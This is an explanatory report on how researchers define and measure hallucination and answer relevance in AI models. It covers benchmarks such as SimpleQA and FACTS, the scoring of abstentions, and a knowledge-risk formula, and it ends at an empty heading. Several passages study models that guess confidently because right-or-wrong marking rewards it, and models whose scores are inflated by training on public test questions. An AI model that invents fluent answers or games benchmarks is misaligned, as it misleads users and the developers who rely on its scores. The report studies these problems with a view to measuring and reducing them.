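# Measuring hallucination and answer relevance to judge how far users can trust generative AI

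## What is being measured: false answers, irrelevant answers and user trust

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content on request. Text assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which capture the statistical patterns of a very large body of writing. People use these assistants to look things up, summarise documents and get advice. The answers are almost always fluent, but some are false and others are true but don't address the question, and readers can seldom tell from the wording. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations, though they disagree about what else the word covers. How often false or irrelevant answers occur needs to be measured separately from how often people believe and act on them.

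### How a model produces a fluent falsehood

A language model writes an answer by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment from the words so far, picking one, adding it and repeating. No step in this procedure looks up facts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, moves the model's probabilities towards those of the training text. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, so the model gets them right. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, but a date usually comes after "was born on", so the model produces one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

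*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of that work published in *Nature*, gives a rough lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof of the bound uses the fact that a model that generated only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so a model must generate errors where the training text gives no basis for telling them apart.

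Later training reduces these errors, partly by teaching the model to abstain (to decline or say that it does not know), but does not remove them. One reason is that developers choose between models using tests on which a lucky guess earns a point and an abstention earns nothing. Another is that a model's word scores can favour answering an unanswerable question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small open models just before the first word of an answer. They compared the highest score given to any word that would begin an answer with the highest given to any word that would begin an abstention. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models behind commercial assistants are far larger, so this percentage should not be applied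 to them.

### Four answers to one question

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" It was Jon Fosse. An assistant might reply in any of these ways:

| Answer | True? | Addresses the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Fosse won it. | Yes | Yes |
| Haruki Murakami writes novels about alienation. | Yes | No |
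| Haruki Murakami won it. | No | Yes |
| I don't know who won. | No claim about the prize | Declined |

Truth and relevance vary independently, so they need separate measurements. Answer relevance is how far an answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. The Murakami sentence in the second row contains no falsehood, so a fact-checker who looked only at that sentence would pass it, but a reader who asked for a winner and received a novelist's name may well draw the wrong conclusion.

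Real answers often mix true and false claims. "Jon Fosse, a Swedish novelist, won it" names the right man but gives him the wrong country. Alansari and Luqman (2026) call this partial hallucination in *HalluScore*, a set of 827 test questions in Arabic. They define it as a response that deals with the main question but adds invented facts, and they record it among the responses they count as not hallucinated. Another evaluator could count the same answers as failures and report a higher hallucination rate for the same model.

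### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Liu and colleagues recount that summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage of a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning shifted towards false claims about the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations in this newer sense as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

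Both senses of "hallucination" are in use, and the same answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, the source passage says that water has a smell. A model that writes "water is odorless" has hallucinated by the older definition but told the truth by the newer one. The two senses have separate terms. Factuality is agreement with established facts about the world, while faithfulness, or groundedness, is support in a designated source, whether or not that source is true. An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

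In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a third definition, in which a hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. They treat factuality as a separate problem. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination by their definition because it matches the training data. A description of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed would count as a hallucination.

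This distinction is useful because newer information would correct the Tokyo answer but not the invented bookshop. It is hard to apply from outside, though, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and ask about things that do not exist and so cannot be in any training data. But for the person who asked, the Tokyo answer is as wrong as an invented one. When the concern is users, it is more useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its designated source does not support. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate then has to state whether it counts false statements or unsupported ones.

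Researchers also define the subtypes of hallucination differently. "Intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the source, while "extrinsic" ones were originally statements that could not be verified from the source, whether or not they were true. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements inconsistent with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict "the training data or external reality". Two reported rates of extrinsic hallucination may therefore count different things.

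Liu and colleagues would settle such disputes by having evaluators disclose three things: the reference that fixes what is true (a document, database or set of facts), which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. Disclosure makes these choices visible, though Liu and colleagues concede that they remain contestable. Without these details, a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test automatic hallucination detectors, makes a similar practical point, that scores from different tests are directly comparable only when the tests agree closely enough on what they count, in what units, and on what kinds of material.

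### Confabulation and ordinary error

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids the word "hallucination". The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) instead uses "confabulation" for the production of confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. In a footnote, NIST reports that commenters objected to "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to a machine, which is itself a risk. "Confabulation" is not obviously better in this respect, since it also names a human symptom, the sincere reporting of false memories. It also already has a narrower technical meaning. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes falsehoods that a model produces persistently, for instance because its training data repeats a myth, from random but plausible ones, and notes that some researchers use "confabulation"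 only for the random kind.

NIST's term also covers output that diverges from the prompt, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists departure from an explicit instruction as a type of hallucination. Under these definitions, some irrelevant answers are hallucinations. They are still worth counting separately from false answers, because a user can often catch an irrelevant answer by rereading the question but usually lacks the knowledge or source needed to catch a false one.

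On most accounts, not every error is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues limit the term to plausible falsehoods, which excludes misspellings. Liu and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an error caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude planning errors, where the picture is right but the action is poor, and incentive errors, where training has led the model to answer confidently despite its internal uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, defining hallucination as answering despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers see hallucination as a problem of misplaced confidence. The disagreement matters to someone trying to repair a model, but an evaluator who reads only the answers cannot tell which cause was at work, and knowing the cause does not help a user who acts on a wrong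 date.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards an assistant, while trustworthiness is a property of the assistant. If a test shows that an assistant answers 95% of some class of questions correctly, that accuracy is part of its trustworthiness. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, though they dispute whether the recipient of trust has to be human. Both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task, so an assistant may deserve trust on cookery but not on tax.

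For an evaluation, it helps to define trust as the user's belief that an answer is correct, and reliance as acting on that answer. The two often occur together, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, because it was easier to reach and spared them from asking a person. A study of that kind cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show why a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

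The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting every answer is a weak substitute. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who believes everything it says will also be right 95% of the time, but without using any judgement, and will accept all of its wrong answers.

### Knowledge risk

Knowledge risk, as a working definition, is the risk that a user takes a false, unsupported or irrelevant answer as knowledge and acts on it. The term has no fixed definition, and none of the twelve risks in NIST's volume bears the name. It falls mainly under two of them, confabulation and "human-AI configuration", the latter of which includes over-reliance. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, links its entry for hallucination to both NIST's confabulation and "overreliance" in a list from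 the security organisation OWASP. The entry defines inaccuracy relative to the model's training data or input, a qualification missing from an earlier wording in IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI*. The closest term to knowledge risk is "knowledge-level information", one of four classes of AI output in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025).

NIST measures risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Applied to answers, and assuming that a user acts on any bad answer that escapes notice, this gives a simple expression for the expected loss per answer:

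knowledge risk = e × (1 − n) × c

Here e is the share of answers that are bad, n is the chance that the user notices a bad answer in time, and c is the average harm from acting on one. An invented example shows why e alone is not enough to measure risk. Assistant A gives 100 bad answers in every 1,000, and its users notice 90 of them. Assistant B gives only 40, but its errors are subtler and users notice half. Users therefore miss 10 bad answers from A and 20 from B, so if the average harm is the same, B carries twice the risk even though it is more accurate.

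The three quantities are also not independent. NIST warns that people may come to over-rely on these systems as they grow more reliable, so that n falls along with e. Invented reasoning and citations that accompany a wrong answer may lower n further. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone have the same effect, but calls this speculative until tested. The value of c depends almost entirely on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) observes that hallucination may not matter at all in brainstorming for fiction. Averages can also mislead if the most harmful errors are the hardest to spot, so an evaluator with enough data should calculate the loss for each kind of question and add up the results.

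### The order of work in an evaluation

Shao mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences. To find out beforehand how far customers could trust such an assistant, an airline would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Choose the target. Here it is faithfulness to the airline's current fare rules, together with relevance to the customer's question. The evaluators also decide which document prevails if two disagree.
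2. Get reference answers, the answers that staff establish as correct before the test begins.
3. Put the questions to the assistant under the conditions that customers will meet, with the same access to documents and search, and keep every reply.
4. Grade each reply. The grader may be a person or another model, and must be able to record an abstention as something other than an error.
5. Turn the grades into scores, which requires a decision about how much worse a wrong answer is than none.
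6. Check the grader against careful human judgement on a sample, since its mistakes pass straight into the scores.
7. Study users. Do customers believe the wrong answers as readily as the right ones, and which do they act on?
8. Check the assistant in use, where customers ask things that nobody put in the test and the fare rules change.

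## Building a set of questions with known answers

An evaluator has to know the right answers to count a model's wrong ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, put to many models in the same way. Several of the choices made in building one change the score that a model gets.

### Memory, search or a supplied document

The builder first decides what the model may consult. The model can answer from memory, search the web, or work from a document supplied with the question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Google benchmarks with a separate set for each condition: FACTS Parametric for memory (a model's "parameters" are the numbers that store what it learned in training), FACTS Search for web search, and FACTS Grounding for supplied documents. A fourth set covers questions about images.

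Questions that test a model's memory can be useless for testing how well it searches. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned-up version of OpenAI's memory test SimpleQA, that models score almost perfectly once they have tools such as search, so the set can't separate good searchers from bad ones. For FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues therefore wanted questions that a single search would seldom answer. They made some by replacing the name in a simple question with a description, so a question about John Lennon's birthplace became "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Others combined facts from several Wikipedia pages or from Google's database of facts, and people wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions by hand. The team dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered without searching, though other models may still answer some of the rest from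 memory because their training data differs. All models use the same search engine, because otherwise the scores would partly measure the engine.

Requests about a supplied document usually have no short reference answer. Each item in FACTS Grounding consists of a document, a request such as one for a summary, and an instruction to use only the document, which also serves as the reference. An airline testing an assistant on its fare rules would supply the rules in this way.

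### Writing questions with one answer

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflect the interest of many users, then chose the least frequent topics that still qualified, because popular subjects would have made the test too easy. They also required Wikipedia to contain each answer. Like Bang and colleagues, they assumed that models have trained on Wikipedia, so a model that misses a question was most likely trained on the fact but failed to recall it.

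Each question must be about a single fact and have only one correct answer, and it must be clear what kind of answer is expected (a place, a date, a person). The team ruled out yes/no questions because a model can guess them. The fact must also be stable or tied to a date. Typical items are "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas) and "triphosgene boiling point (°C)" (206, with 203 to 206 accepted). Some items fit the rules less well, such as "cristian mijares record", whose reference answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer and the question has no date, so one more fight would make the answer wrong.

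Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had set similar rules for the original SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so they had to ask which city or which company. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and to name the season when asking about a television character's partner.

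Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, automated the writing of questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that takes facts from authoritative publications, turns them into questions, and revises or discards the poor ones. It produced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One draft, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", had many correct answers, so the program changed it to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The program discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because a good programmer has no reason to know it.

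Automation makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, since people are needed only for review, but it also makes the whole set depend on one model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing of the questions may suit other models in the GPT-5 family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. FACTS Parametric is closer to what the public looks up, while AA-Omniscience is closer to what professionals need at work, so the choice between the two sets depends partly on whose questions matter.

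### Checking the answers with people

For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro used search to propose the first answers, and the team kept only questions for which the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. After the team filtered the questions for difficulty, three people independently checked each remaining question and answer. They had to consult the wider web as well as the page supplied, and find a Wikipedia article that confirmed the fact. They rejected an answer if reliable sources contradicted it, if they could find no support for it, or if the matter was in dispute. They could also correct a faulty item as long as they kept the user's original intent, and another person then reviewed the new version.

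For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues instead had a second person answer each question without seeing the first person's answer. They kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Blind answering is probably better at catching mistakes than showing checkers the answer, because people who see a plausible answer may look for a page that confirms it and stop there. Three people who see the same answer can all make the same mistake. The FACTS procedure partly offsets this by using more checkers and treating disputed answers as wrong.

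### Selecting hard questions

Many builders also remove easy questions. Cheng and colleagues tested their candidate questions on five strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept only the questions that all five missed. SimpleQA used a milder rule, in which its question writers saw four answers, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and continued with a question if at least one answer was wrong.

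If a builder keeps the questions that one model gets wrong, that model starts at a disadvantage in comparisons with others. The FACTS team therefore filtered with open-weight models, because their main comparison covers commercial ones. To check that SimpleQA was not hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which scored low too. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues filtered with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and two later Claude models then scored significantly lower on the new set than on SimpleQA, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher. A filter that penalised the models used in it and closely related ones would produce roughly this pattern, although the Gemini models' scores hardly changed.

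Filtering for difficulty also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidate questions, 300 of them with a wrong reference answer. The filter removes the 90% of the 9,700 sound questions that the models answer correctly, leaving 970. The models almost never match a wrong reference answer, so nearly all of the 300 faulty questions remain, and their share rises from 3% to about 24%. Human checking therefore needs to come after the filter, as it did for FACTS Parametric.

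### How question sets fail

Even careful checking leaves some wrong reference answers. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The grader was mistaken about 15 of them, another 7 were incomplete, and 6 contradicted the source that the person had cited. The remaining 28 revealed faults in the questions, so the team put SimpleQA's label error, the share of questions with a faulty reference answer, at around 3%. For one question, history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve. Another asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years.

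The true figure may be higher, because this check misses any mistake that all three people took from the same source. Label error matters more when models do well. If the grader marks 60% of a model's answers wrong, three points of label error make little difference. If it marks 6% wrong, up to half of the model's apparent mistakes may be faults in the test.

Haas and colleagues set out to repair SimpleQA and ended with fewer than a quarter of its questions.

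| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all three filtering models answer correctly | 1,000 |

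The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model with a gap in that one subject lost points repeatedly. Almost a third of the answers in the set were dates. Haas and colleagues also corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer to a question about UN Volunteers was 8,282, and under the old instructions the grader rejected 8,333. The new range of 8,199 to 8,365 includes it.

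The step that dealt with ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, four times SimpleQA's estimated label error. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Haas and colleagues discarded numerical questions when sources differed by more than 5%, and their earlier steps had already favoured hard questions, which tend to include the faulty ones. Still, anyone who reuses only a benchmark's hard questions should expect a higher rate of bad reference answers than its builders estimated for the whole set.

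Reference answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) points out that researchers still rely heavily on older sets such as Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, which nobody has systematically updated. On these sets, a model can lose points for giving the current answer. Supplying a passage that is also outdated may make matters worse, since models tend to follow the supplied text over what they learned in training. SimpleQA's rule about naming the season or year guards against outdated answers. For FACTS Search, three checkers had to agree that an answer was unlikely to change within five years.

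Once a test and its answers are on the web, later models may train on them and answer correctly without knowing much else about the subject. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates scores. Test builders therefore keep some questions private. Google withholds 1,052 questions, half of FACTS Parametric, and its data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its 6,000 questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

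Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the revised test of October 2026, compares public and private scores for 86 models. It uses the net score, which is correct minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. Public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect match, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This agreement is weak evidence against leaks because, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explains in announcing the revision, the company had adjusted the new public set so that its results would match the private ones. The agreement is mainly useful as a baseline, since a gap that opens among later models would suggest that they had trained on the public questions.

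Question sets also become too easy. When the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them, as happened with the older sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. AA-Omniscience needed revision within a year. The best net score at its launch in November 2025 was 4.8, while Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on the revised version. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, the revision removed saturated questions and the 600 published ones, corrected faulty questions and added new ones, leaving 3,000. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median change was only 0.6, so some models must have lost much more than most. The company attributes the fall to the new selection of questions and warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

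### What the error rate on a hard set means

FACTS Parametric contains only questions that five models missed. If another model gets 40% of them wrong, its users won't necessarily find anything near 40% of its answers wrong. According to this objection, the error rate depends largely on the question set, so doubling the number of human checkers wouldn't make it an estimate of how often users meet errors.

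The arithmetic supports the objection. Let h be the share of users' questions that are as hard as those in the test, a the model's error rate on these hard questions, and b its error rate on all the others. The share of bad answers that users receive, which is the e in the expression for knowledge risk, is then:

e = h × a + (1 − h) × b

A benchmark filtered to keep only hard questions estimates a model's error rate on those questions, but not its error rate on other questions or the share of users' questions that are hard. If the model gets 40% of hard questions and 1% of the others wrong, its overall error rate is about 3% when one question in twenty is hard, but about 13% when three in ten are. Even the estimate for hard questions applies only to questions like those the builder collected.

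Haas and colleagues show how much the selection of questions affects a model's score. After each step of their repair, they scored the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by combining its accuracy over all questions with its accuracy over those it tried to answer. The score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed or corrected bad reference answers, then fell to 55.6 when they dropped 73 questions that the filtering models had all answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that their grouping of models by reliability will hold on questions of a different difficulty.

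Builders can reply that hard questions are better than easy ones for comparing models and following progress. If two models both get about 99% of ordinary questions right, a test of 1,000 such questions yields roughly ten errors each, too few to rank them. Hard questions also create many more cases where a model lacks the answer, which show whether it abstains or invents one. Comparisons between models seem to change less than scores do when the questions change. Artificial Analysis describes results on the revised AA-Omniscience as mostly in line with those on the old version.

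This is a good defence of using hard sets to compare models, provided the filter did not favour some of the models being compared. It doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to know how often users will meet errors. A result on FACTS Parametric can be evidence that one model makes fewer errors than another on difficult factual questions, but it can't establish what percentage of users' questions a model will get wrong. An airline that needs that percentage has to draw a random sample of its customers' questions, keep the easy ones, and work out the correct answers itself. If errors are rare, the sample will have to be large.

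### Questions about an artificial world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids disputed facts by asking about small artificial worlds, where a computer program tracks the complete state. The experimenters set the three things that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* asks evaluators to disclose: the truth, the model's view of it and the rule for conflicts.

The simplest world is a grid of rooms containing objects, doors and hazards such as fire and flood. A model reads a description of what is visible and answers questions such as whether a given object is there, how many there are, or what will happen after a certain move. A program works out the correct answers from the state of the grid. Some levels include a notice board that contradicts what the model has already observed, and the correct answer is then the one that matches the observation. There are 839 questions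 on 33 levels. Another 350 questions concern chess. The experimenters take positions from real puzzles and play random legal moves, usually 14, so that a model is unlikely to have seen the resulting position in training. A chess program then computes the answers.

Leaks and outdated answers are much smaller problems here because the experimenters can generate new worlds. They can also change one condition and hold the others fixed. On the grid, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about directly visible things but 25.3% of questions about causes and consequences. In one type of level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong more often with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%), which would be very hard to establish with questions about the real world.

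This method makes the answers certain but the test less relevant to ordinary factual questions. A model that tracks a flood across a grid perfectly may still invent a person's birthday. Many researchers would call a mistake about where the water will be in a few moves a reasoning error, but Liu and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the reference world.

Their third world is more realistic, but its answers are less certain. It consists of records of an AI agent doing software tasks at a Linux command line, with 529 questions about what happened. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from the records and from snapshots of the files. It also rated each question for difficulty and for whether the record settled the answer, and the experimenters kept only those with high ratings on both. The reference answers therefore depend partly on a model's judgement, and the error rates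 again apply to questions selected for difficulty. The strongest models did worst on questions where the right response was that the record did not contain enough information. GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of these wrong, compared with 5.9% of the whole set.

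## Scoring answers when a model may decline

A model that lacks a fact can guess or decline to answer. An evaluator has to decide how to score a declined answer relative to a wrong one, and that decision can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Four grades and five scores

Jackson and colleagues sort the answers in AA-Omniscience into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is "24.8". They grade "25" as partly correct, since it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model gives no figure, because it is unsure or needs more context, they grade the response "not attempted". SimpleQA uses the same grades except for "partly correct".

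Let R be the number of right answers, P the partly right ones, W the wrong ones, D the declined ones and N the total. Suppose two invented models take a test of 1,000 questions and give no partly right answers. Model A gets 600 right and 350 wrong, and declines 50. Model B gets 400 right and 60 wrong, and declines 540. Evaluators commonly use five scores:

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
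| Accuracy | R / N | 60% | 40% |
| Attempted accuracy | R / (R + P + W) | 63% | 87% |
| F1 | 2R / (N + R + P + W) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Hallucination rate | W / (P + W + D) | 87.5% | 10% |
| Net score | 100 × (R − W) / N | 25 | 34 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This simplifies to the formula above. Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. Model A leads on accuracy and F1, and model B leads on the other three measures.

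Accuracy treats a wrong answer and a declined one alike. If B had invented wrong answers to the 540 questions it declined, its accuracy would still be 40%. Attempted accuracy ignores declined questions, so a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 999 would score 100%. The two scores are more useful together. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on the FACTS memory test, GPT-5 got 55.7% of all questions right but 64.3% of those it attempted, because it declined 13%. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%.

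F1 combines the two in one number, but it is lenient towards guessing. An extra answer with probability q of being right adds, on average, 2q to the numerator of the F1 formula and 1 to the denominator. It therefore raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F1. Model B, with an F1 of 0.55, would gain from any guess with a better than 27% chance of being right. This threshold cannot exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, which probably should decline most often.

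### What a wrong answer costs

The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. An evaluator can change the penalty for a wrong answer to any value L, which makes the total R − L × W. On the 1,000 questions, A then gets 600 − 350L points and B gets 400 − 60L. The two totals are equal when 200 = 290L, or L is about 0.69. A is the better model if the penalty is smaller than that, and B is better if it is larger.

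The same figure is easier to understand by looking at the extra questions A attempted. If the two models otherwise gave the same answers, A's results are B's plus 490 more answers, 200 of them right and 290 wrong. Choosing A then means accepting extra answers that are right 41% of the time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

If a wrong answer about fare rules costs the airline four times as much as a right answer saves, A's total is −800 and B's is 160. Having no assistant and leaving every question to the staff would score 0, so the airline would lose money by installing A, the more accurate model. When an evaluator publishes all four counts, readers can repeat this calculation with their own penalty, which they can't do from accuracy alone.

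A declined answer need not score zero, since customers may resent an assistant that keeps sending them elsewhere. Whether the model should answer depends on how the score for declining compares with the scores for right and wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined one −0.2, answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above 40%, compared with 50% when declining scores 0.

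### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations survive the later stages of training partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has probability q of being right, a guess earns q points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than declining. They prove that under this scoring, declining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

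A model that declines whenever it is unsure will therefore score below an otherwise similar one that always guesses. The *Nature* version of the paper gives a real example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues also looked at how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which models to release. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that adding a separate hallucination test won't change much while the better-known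 tests all reward guessing, and they want to change how those tests are marked.

The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but its claim about developers is harder to establish. A developer who tracks accuracy may also track error rates, and the survey of benchmarks does not show how any company weighed the two.

### Setting the penalty

Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. With a penalty of L, a model that is right with probability q earns on average:

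q − (1 − q) × L

This is more than zero, the score for declining, only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). An evaluator who wants models to answer only above some confidence t can rearrange this to get the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, which gives the net score, while 75% needs a penalty of 3 and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold, and the *Nature* version uses 3.) At exactly 75% confidence, an answer earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as declining. Giving 1 point for a right answer, the threshold t for a declined one and 0 for a wrong one produces the same ranking and may be easier to explain. If declining earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

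Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise, a model's score depends partly on whether its developer happened to choose the level of caution the evaluator had in mind. AA-Omniscience partly does this. Its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong, but they don't specify how much better. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

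All this assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right, which needs a test of its own.

### An experiment with four models

To see how marking might affect a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tried out a simple technique for reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. They ran this on the whole of SimpleQA with four models. They report accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers:

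| Model | Right, without → with the technique | Wrong, without → with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, while its rate of wrong answers fell by 30 points. Many users would welcome that trade-off, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique for all four models. With a penalty of 1, the technique improved every model's score, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

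These first results come from questions that did not mention a penalty. When the question did state one, the technique helped all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of zero, however, the experimenters changed the technique so that a model whose two answers disagreed picked the better one instead of declining. The experiment therefore shows that a system that is told the penalty can switch between guessing and declining to avoid a lower score, whether or not the penalty is zero. It doesn't show that declining is harmless to accuracy.

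Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without the technique. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. But the models adjusted too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the technique and would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections to penalising errors

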